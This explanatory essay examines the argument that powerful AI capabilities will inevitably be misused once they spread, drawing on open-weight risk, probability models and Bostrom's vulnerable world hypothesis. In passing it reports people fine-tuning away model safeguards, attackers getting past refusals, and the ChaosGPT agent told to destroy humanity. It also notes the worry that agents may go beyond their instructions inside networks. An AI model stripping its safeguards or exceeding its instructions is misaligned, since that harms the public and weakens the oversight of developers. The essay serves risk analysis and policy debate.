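# The claim that powerful AI models will inevitably be misused once they spread, and the case for acting early

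## The argument and its premises

Many people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that once a dangerous AI capability is widely available, some person or group will use it to do great harm, so governments and companies must act before it spreads. Researchers have made versions of this argument since at least 2018, mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic acted on the argument by declining to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's skill at breaking into software.

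### What spreads when a model spreads

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The developer ends up with a very long list of numbers. Copying the list costs next to nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

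The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests to a service. The developer can watch for abuse, shut out a user or withdraw the model. It can also add safeguards, measures that make the model refuse harmful requests or that detect and block them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but most of these releases leave out the training data and the training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

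A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but it cannot undo an open release, because the copies run on other people's machines with no link back to the developer. Recalling the model would require finding and deleting every copy. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, add that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or trace an abuse to its source. It also cannot force users to install a fix.

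The safeguards are also easy to remove. Users can undo a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose, and one person can then share the altered copy with everybody else. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) describes a search of Hugging Face, a website where people share models, for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated". The search found about 7,000 models that users had tuned to have no safeguards. The best methods for protecting refusals after a model's main training withstood a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, perhaps a couple of hundred. Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data did roughly ten times better. The 7,000 models are good evidence that people routinely remove safeguards, but they are not necessarily all dangerous, because removing safeguards doesn't make a weak model more capable.

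Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the added danger from frontier models (the most capable at a given time) to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Openness also has benefits, since security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own infrastructure, and researchers can study its inner workings. Casper considers the risks of open-weight models urgent, but also thinks it is hard to overstate how much these models help safety research.

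Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developers to many users, can happen without publication. A rival can train an equally capable model, a spy can steal the weights, or outsiders can get into a closed service. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a policy analysis from spring 2026, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

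### What counts as misuse

Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to cause harm. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) used a similar definition, which covered cases where someone intends to undermine the security of others but excluded unintended harms such as biased algorithms and indirect ones such as mass unemployment. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also separated malicious use from competition between developers, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape human control.

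Misuse is deliberate, as when a criminal strips a model's safeguards and then writes malware with it. If a company fine-tunes the same model on harmless records and weakens its safeguards without noticing, that is an accident. Tse and colleagues report that ordinary datasets can have this effect.

AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer with little supervision, can cause harm even if no criminal uses them and they have not spread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos records that the company held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use an early version widely, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public largely for a different reason, which was what other people might do with it.

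Some cases are borderline. In 2023 an open-source project turned OpenAI's model GPT-4 into an agent, named it ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets, but got no further. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly classify the episode as malicious use because a person chose the aim, even though software carried out the steps.

The distinction between misuse and accidents matters because the argument depends on what people want. Even a long record of accidents is not evidence that anyone wants to cause a disaster. The remedies also differ, since keeping a model away from criminals does not stop an agent from going beyond its instructions inside its developer's network.

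### The argument in seven claims

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and two conclusions, which are claims 5 and 7.

1. Some AI capability lets a small group do great harm.
2. Any fixed capability becomes cheap and widespread.
3. Among the many people who then have it, some will want to use it for harm.
4. Defences will not stop every attempt.
5. So serious misuse will happen.
6. The means of control shrink as the capability spreads.
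7. So action must come early.

Claims 1, 2, 4 and 6 are empirical, so evidence about models, prices, attacks and defences can support or undermine them. Claims 3 and 5 are about probability, because nobody can predict who will attack or when. Claim 7 is about policy, and facts can't settle it without a judgement about the drawbacks of early action and how much harm it would have to prevent to justify them.

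The evidence for claim 1, that a small group could do great harm, varies by field. In 1995, without AI, five members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poisonous liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, by Hendrycks and colleagues' count. It is less clear how much AI would add to such an attempt. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much material obstacles still hold novices back. According to the report, the evidence on software vulnerabilities is much firmer. The claim is therefore best supported for cyberattacks, although much of the fear is about pandemics.

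Claim 2 depends on the word "fixed". A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as writing a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software), not whatever the best model can do at the time. The claim can hold even if the best developers stay ahead forever, as long as what they can do today later becomes available to almost anyone. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Casper put the gap at a few months that same month, but cautioned against trusting the benchmarks behind such figures too much.

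Claim 3, that some of the new holders will want to do harm, is persuasive because there would be so many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of such people, so AI assistants that multiplied the number would multiply the risk. This holds only if the newcomers are, on average, as able and as inclined to attack as the people who could already do it. That is a substantial assumption, and the newcomers could be either more or less dangerous than it implies.

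Claim 4 is the easiest to accept. The same November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* reports tests in which skilled attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But claim 5 requires at least one grave attack to succeed, and claim 4 alone does not establish this, because the successful attacks might all be minor. Brundage and colleagues expected governments and large corporations, which have the most to lose, to adopt defences first, and inferred that the most massive harms were also the least likely. They worried about small firms, individuals and states without resources, whose defences were poor.

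Claim 6 rests largely on the facts about weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, because the models spread across borders and cannot be withdrawn. Other kinds of control remain, however. Police can still arrest a criminal who uses a published model, and a software company can still fix the flaw he was counting on.

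### From a forecast to a decision

Brundage and colleagues began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The 26 authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Helen Toner, who has since argued for building defences in the interval before a capability becomes widely available. They reasoned that a program that looks for flaws in software is as useful to an intruder as to the person who repairs them. Once trained, a system is cheap to run and copy, and other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. They concluded that more people would be able to carry out attacks, that attacks would become more frequent, and that targets once not worth the trouble would become worthwhile. Their example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches one victim and writes a message tailored to that person. A fraudster who automates the research can write to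 thousands of people.

They had no doubt that misuse would grow as the use of AI grew, just as criminals had taken up electricity and computer networks. They were much less sure who would come out ahead, and one of the bleaker outcomes they described was a continuing run of low- to medium-level attacks. They thought that limits on the spread of code would probably not succeed fully, since some people would not comply and capable states could steal the code. Even so, they wanted work to start at once on defences and, where appropriate, on experiments with more restricted ways of sharing research.

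The philosopher Nick Bostrom soon afterwards extended the argument to technologies of every kind. By the time Hendrycks and colleagues wrote, the concern had shifted from a larger number of attacks to a single catastrophic one. They wrote that when many people have a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause significant devastation. They applied the point to careless developers as well. If a dozen laboratories could publish a risky model and eleven refuse, the twelfth can still publish it. They warned that it might be too late to act once more advanced systems exist, and proposed that developers show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before publishing it. They also saw a danger in this remedy, because confining powerful AI to a trusted few could help a totalitarian government entrench itself.

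On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it already had a capability of the kind these writers had in mind. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it reported that its model Mythos had found thousands of severe, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. It wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and that defenders needed to act now.

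AI companies have an interest in making their products sound formidable, and critics have called such warnings marketing. But an outside evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found the model more capable than earlier ones, most clearly in simulated multi-stage attacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was not alone in building such models or in considering a restricted release. In an interview for Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws. This was one expert's estimate on the day of the announcement, but it shows how short an interval people had in mind. By then, criminals and state-backed hackers were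 already using AI in their operations.

### Accepting one conclusion without the other

The first five claims don't cover what early action would achieve or what its drawbacks would be. A person can therefore be certain that serious misuse is coming and still oppose acting early, because the available measures might not work or might do more damage than they prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who move too soon risk ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

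Instead of acting early, software companies have long shipped products expecting to fix flaws as they come to light. Someone who thinks defenders learn mostly from real attacks could want AI misuse handled the same way. Just Security raises the problem of speed. Customers take weeks or months to install a fix, while an attacker with a model like Mythos might need only minutes or hours to exploit a flaw.

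More often, people disagree about which early action to take. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restrictions on access are excessive, concentrate power in a few companies and draw attention away from strengthening infrastructure. The alternative it recommends is also a step to take before the attacks arrive.

It is at least as coherent to support early action without believing that misuse is inevitable. A modest chance of a very large harm can justify a precaution, just as people insure their houses without believing that they will burn down. Brundage and colleagues disagreed among themselves about much of the future but still called for immediate precautions. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote conditionally that the capabilities would "potentially" reach careless actors and that the consequences "could be severe". The company's safety policy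 did not require it to hold Mythos back, according to a footnote in its *System Card*.

This argument does not require a disaster to have happened already. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is not evidence of safety. That is a little too strong, because each year without such misuse while capable models are in circulation should lower the estimated risk somewhat. But the estimate can fall a long way before a precaution that imposes little burden stops being worthwhile, and the case for that precaution never depends on misuse being inevitable.

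## What it means to call misuse inevitable

Claim 5 is that serious misuse will happen. People often go further and say that misuse is inevitable, a matter of "when, not if". They may mean that somebody will misuse AI, that somebody will misuse it catastrophically, that this will happen soon, or that nothing can prevent it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

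Some people already misuse AI, so no forecast is needed to show that some will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, although it adds that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Brundage and colleagues had expected such misuse, since a general-purpose technology eventually becomes easier to use than to avoid.

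Catastrophic misuse is still a forecast, and informed people don't treat it as certain. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over the years 2025 to 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. That is very high for a disaster of that size, but far from inevitable. The figure also covers more than misuse, because the study itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes in this category AI systems that develop dangerous capabilities by themselves.

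Such a forecast also depends heavily on the period it covers. If the risk of a catastrophe were one in five in every five-year period, the chance of at least one within fifty years would be 89%. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a catastrophe is unlikely by 2030 and very likely by 2075.

The experts' comments give little support to the idea that nothing can be done. In one comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert predicts that mandatory tests before release, controls on computing power and incident reporting would make the worst outcomes less likely but leave "material residual risk". In another, an expert says that practical measures could not keep deaths from dangerous AI capabilities below 100. Both comments are pessimistic about eliminating the risk, which is much harder than reducing it.

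### One attempt among many people

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates how the number of people one person could harm has grown, from perhaps five with a rock to 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. These figures don't measure how likely anyone is to do such harm. A short formula gives that likelihood if we know how many people there are and how likely each of them is to try.

Suppose that n people have a capability, and that each has a chance p of trying to do great harm with it in a given year. The chance that a particular person doesn't try is 1 − p. Suppose also that their choices are independent, so that what one person does makes nobody else more or less likely to act. Then the chance that nobody tries is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person tries is whatever remains:

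1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each person with the capability has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting misuse in a given year. If 1,000 people have the capability, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.1% a year. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63% a year, even though no individual has become more dangerous. A million people would make one attempt a year on average, but the chance is below 100% because some years would have more than one attempt and others would have none.

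The figure of one in a million is only an illustration, since estimates of how many people want mass harm are scarce and uncertain. The result depends on p as much as on n. The philosopher Émile Torres made this point in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) with two imaginary worlds. In one, almost everybody has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but everybody is peaceful. In the other, there is only one such weapon and only a quarter of the population can reach it, but everybody is a psychopath. The second world is more dangerous, even though fewer people have access to such a weapon.

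Torres also applied the formula to accidents. If 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, the chance that at least one of them would press it in that decade would be about 99%. Because the formula works the same way for deliberate and accidental harm, a high result is evidence about misuse only if p measures the intention to do harm.

An attempt can also fail, so to get each person's chance of carrying out a successful attack, we have to multiply p by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is about 63%, but if only one attempt in a hundred gets past the defences and does great harm, the yearly risk of such harm is about 1%.

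The record of terrorism shows how much more likely a deadly attack can be than a very large one. Clauset and Woodard, in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), analysed 13,274 deadly terrorist events from 1968 to 2007, nearly one a day. They estimated a roughly 11–35% chance of at least one event as large as the 11 September 2001 attacks during those forty years. They concluded that the 2001 attacks, though less likely than not, should not count as a statistical outlier.

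### Adding up the years

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. If the rate stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without the event is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance that it happens is about 63%. This is the same figure as for a million people at one in a million each, because in both cases the separate chances add up to one. After 500 years the chance is above 99%, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

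People made this argument about nuclear war long before they made it about AI. In *Nuclear War*, an essay from the last years of the Cold War, the engineer Martin Hellman compared deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with one bullet in a 600-chamber revolver has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but will die eventually. Hellman thought that halving the number of nuclear weapons would only delay the disaster, but that it could be prevented. He concluded that "we cannot continue on our present course forever", and that people had to reduce each of the small risks at its source.

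A single cut in the hazard rate delays the event, as Hellman said, but repeated cuts can make it unlikely ever to happen. Suppose that the rate starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years. The yearly risks then add up to only about 15 percentage points, however long we wait, and the chance that the event ever happens is about 14%. Joseph Nye cites a similar calculation for nuclear war by the physicist Richard Garwin in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). If the risk is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance that nuclear war ever happens is 5%.

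| Yearly risk | Chance within 10 years | Within 100 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 10% | 63% | certain |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| 1%, falling by a fifth every year | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% in the first year, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 3% | 5% | certain |

The last row shows that an event can be certain to happen eventually even if its risk keeps falling, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, though very slowly. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of the limits to human life, gives the general rule that an event is certain to happen eventually only if the hazard, summed over time, grows without limit. Otherwise the event has a positive chance of never happening, which statisticians call the cure fraction.

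If H is the summed hazard, the chance of the event is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, so the chance is below 100% for any finite H. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses this formula for a danger different from misuse, the loss of control over AI, where a summed hazard of about 1.39 gives a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asked what anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, would need to survive forever. He expressed a falling risk as the number of years at the starting rate that would be equally dangerous. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the whole future is as dangerous as about 15 years at 1%.

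He also pointed out that any constant risk of total destruction, however small, eventually reduces the chance of survival to zero. This supports the claim of "when, not if", because defences seldom remove a danger completely. But if defences cut the risk from 1% a year to 0.01% and then stopped improving, a catastrophe would still be certain eventually, but it would take about 7,000 years for the chance to reach one half. That kind of certainty gives a government no reason to hurry. With the risks in the last row of the table, the chance is still only about 13% after a million years.

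Saying that misuse is a matter of "when, not if" assumes that defences will never improve fast enough to prevent it. That may be true of some capabilities, but it depends on facts about biology, software and policing, and can't be proved just by pointing to the amount of time in which misuse could happen.

### A model of how long civilisations last

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) used the many-actors formula to address the old question of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. He answered that advanced biotechnology might give thousands or millions of individuals the power to end the civilisation that developed it.

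He used E for the number of people, groups or states with that power, and P for each one's yearly chance of using it. A civilisation's chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(E × y), the same formula as before with the number of years added to the exponent. Half of all such civilisations would be gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years.

To gauge E on Earth, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Over eight years, about 1.5 million people had published papers on genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them had published at least five. He reasoned that a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using them, the chance of civilisation ending would reach 1% in about ten years and 50% in about 700. He also imagined hospitals employing a million people who engineered viruses to treat patients.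 To keep the risk to 1% over ten years, each would need a yearly P below one in a billion, which he thought human nature might not allow.

These numbers are much weaker evidence than the mathematics around them. Writing papers on genetic techniques doesn't make someone able to end civilisation, and Sotos acknowledged that far fewer people were engineering artificial organisms. He had no data on P. The result depends only on the product of E and P, so overestimating either tenfold makes the expected survival time ten times too short. His P also includes folly, incompetence and accidents, so the model covers more than misuse. In the model, an attack also never fails once launched.

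Sotos is more persuasive on defences. He argued that people could remain exposed for thousands of years, even if no single weapon goes that long without a defence, because there could be many weapons. If biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, people will be exposed to one or another for a million years. A defence also has to reach people in time, which for a new disease means detecting it, developing a remedy and perhaps making billions of doses.

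This is a good reason to expect some danger every year, but the danger may not stay the same size, and misuse is certain eventually only if the danger doesn't shrink too fast. Sotos kept E and P constant to simplify the model and said they were unlikely to stay constant in a real civilisation. The danger could also grow. In his calculations, if E grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

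### Independence, constant odds and an unchanged world

In real life, one person's actions change what others do. In 1960 C. P. Snow, a British scientist and novelist, called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", but it did not happen. Nye, in The Strategist, explains that sums of this kind can mislead because political crises, unlike coin tosses, affect one another. The danger of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Statisticians have raised a similar doubt about terrorism. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, a note in the journal that published Clauset and Woodard's estimate, records that discussants questioned whether terrorist events are independent and all follow the same distribution.

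People who misuse AI are linked in similar ways. One fix to a widely used program can thwart thousands of attackers, and one published method of getting past a model's safeguards can help thousands. Attempts therefore tend to cluster, so for the same average number of attempts, more years will have none and more will have a great many. This means the formula overstates the chance of at least one attempt in a year, and it does not estimate how bad the worst years might be.

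Assuming that everyone has the same p can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose that the first 1,000 people with a capability each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking each year, and that the next 999,000 would never attack. The yearly risk then stays at 0.1% instead of rising to 63%. But some people may acquire a capability in order to use it. As Sotos noted, one capable person who is certain to act makes the outcome certain.

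Uncertainty about p itself has a different effect. Suppose p is the same for all of a million people, and is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of an attempt in the first year is about 43%, not 63%. Even over many years, that chance can never exceed 50%, because there is an even chance that nobody would ever try. Sotos wrote that allowing P to vary around its average could only make survival less likely. That is true of known differences between people, but not of uncertainty that applies to everyone at once. A forecaster who isn't sure the danger is real has to include that doubt in the total, however many years the forecast covers.

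Defenders can also learn from attacks. The lessons of the first catastrophe come too late to prevent it, but many smaller attacks usually come earlier. This is a reason to expect the hazard from any fixed capability to fall. It is a weaker reason to expect the hazard from AI as a whole to fall, because each new generation of models may bring capabilities that nobody has prepared for. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues expected any balance between criminals and security forces to be short-lived. A particular exploit may well stop being dangerous while the total risk from misuse keeps growing. People also dispute how much damage the attacks would do.

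### The unilateralist's curse

People who release a dangerous capability may mean no harm. In 1859, when Australia had almost no wild rabbits, many people could have introduced them. A grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who mistakenly thinks it is a good idea. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the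 item's value.

In their model, each person wants only what is good for everybody. Each independently estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone would go ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with a dozen it is about 87%. The formula is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, but here p is the chance of an honest mistake.

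An AI developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in much the same position. The lone laboratory that Hendrycks and colleagues worried about might publish a model with biological skills in the hope of speeding up research and saving lives. The formula applies first to developers and then to users. If each of a few developers has a sizeable chance of misjudging the risk, at least one harmful release is likely. Millions of people may then use the model, and even if each has only a tiny chance of attacking, one of them may do so. The curse can help explain how a dangerous capability spreads even if every developer is careful and well-meaning.

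Real developers differ from the people in the model. *Beyond the Binary* describes strategic reasons for releasing weights as well as idealistic ones. The French developer Mistral AI presents its open models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. Such self-interest can make a harmful release more likely than it is in the model. But developers also read much of the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are not independent. If they tend to be right or wrong together, a lone mistaken release is less likely.

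The curse is worse when nobody can undo the action, as with an open-weight release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tested it on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, but open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already performed about as well. A release adds less risk when similar models are already public, however, so the first developer to publish makes the most important decision.

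Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their evidence, following a majority vote or deferring to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

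People who can't consult one another can each require a higher estimated value before acting. If harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, and estimates are as unreliable as in the example above, each of four people should act only when they estimate the value to be above 1. This lowers the chance of a mistaken action in the example from about 50% to about 9%, but it also prevents some beneficial actions.

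Remedies for the unilateralist's curse, such as voting or asking for more caution, don't work on malicious actors, because someone who wants to cause a disaster hasn't misjudged its value to everybody else. These remedies can reduce the number of dangerous releases, but they can't change what people do with a model after its release.

Bostrom and colleagues also note, as an objection to their own proposal, that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The authors reply that people may remember the successes of such rebels better than their failures, and that rebels in earlier centuries faced so much pressure to conform that some extra boldness may have done good. The objection is weaker for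 decisions about publishing a model's weights, because waiting for others to agree may only delay the benefits.

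## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The more harm one person can do with a technology, the more the chance that somebody will misuse it matters. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if an invention made mass destruction easy. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* cites an early version of this worry in a speech that Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

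Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which he puts down to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

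Bostrom's main example starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

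Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the students and professors it shut out would have worked out the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments could then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would have lain around for years. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to "see what would happen" would have destroyed many cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

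### What Bostrom asserts

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the present state of the world, and he defines it by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
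- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population. A wave of cyberattacks that closed hospitals in several countries would be serious misuse but fall far short of this threshold. So the hypothesis could be false even if serious misuse of AI is certain.

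Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not doomed, because the world could leave the default condition in time.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Bostrom's name | How the devastation comes about | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual causes it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
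| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain strong incentives to use their destructive power | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first is safe |
| Type-2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than it is |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

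Misuse by small groups belongs under Type-1, where the danger comes from the number of people who have the capability. Bostrom's examples of this type come from nuclear physics and biology. He mentions AI as a possible source of Type-2a dangers and as a tool of surveillance, but an AI model that let almost anyone start a pandemic that killed billions would fit Type-1.

The more harm each attack does, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same five people could release a disease that killed billions.

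If each attack destroys only one city, it takes hundreds of attackers to cause devastation, but they don't have to coordinate. Bostrom expects there would be hundreds because he assumes that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city. As with the many-actors formula, nobody has measured that chance. Bostrom points to malicious hackers, some of whom act out of curiosity, but concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons.

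### The remedies

The hypothesis concerns a world that keeps developing new technology and stays in the default condition, so Bostrom considers four ways to change that world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people much more effectively, and establishing global governance.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology, which would require people everywhere to stop inventing and would itself be a catastrophe. But he favours avoiding particular dangerous lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which could make weapons-grade material easier to produce. More broadly, he recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection comes first, or at least soon afterwards. This can't solve the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction.

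He finds changing people's motives even less promising. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how destructive a technology will be. Suppose a million people would use it to attack, and devastation could take anywhere from one attacker to a million, with each tenfold range, such as ten to a hundred, equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then helps only if devastation takes more than 500,000 of them, which has about a 5% chance.

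Motives matter more while few people have the technology. Bostrom thinks that if only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it at first, screening job applicants there could make "a meaningful dent" in the risk for a few years. Other measures could follow before the technology became easy to use. The case for acting on AI before a capability spreads is similar.

Secrecy fails if other people can make the same discovery, and restricting materials fails if they are already widely available. Deterrence fails against anyone who doesn't mind being caught. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against Type-1 technologies requires states to monitor their citizens closely enough to stop anybody who starts preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck in a device with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom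 tag". AI analyses the recordings and flags anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of global output in total.

Even if most countries police their own populations, attackers can work from a country that refuses to. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to opt out, including to protect its citizens' right to privacy. Preventing states from opting out would require global governance, which could also stop them from using such technologies against one another.

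Bostrom also explains why waiting until a black ball appears could be a mistake. A blogger might show how anyone could turn last week's scientific article into a weapon, leaving only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. A government could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits it is risky even if nobody intends to put the system into full use.

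He draws a modest conclusion from these scenarios. He presents the possible black ball as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against. He suggests starting with partial measures, especially in biology. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

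### Surveillance as a catastrophic risk

A system that could stop every would-be mass murderer could also stop every rebellion. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots stay in power, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. In an interview with UnHerd, he said humanity might get permanently locked into a terrible state, for example a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could overthrow.

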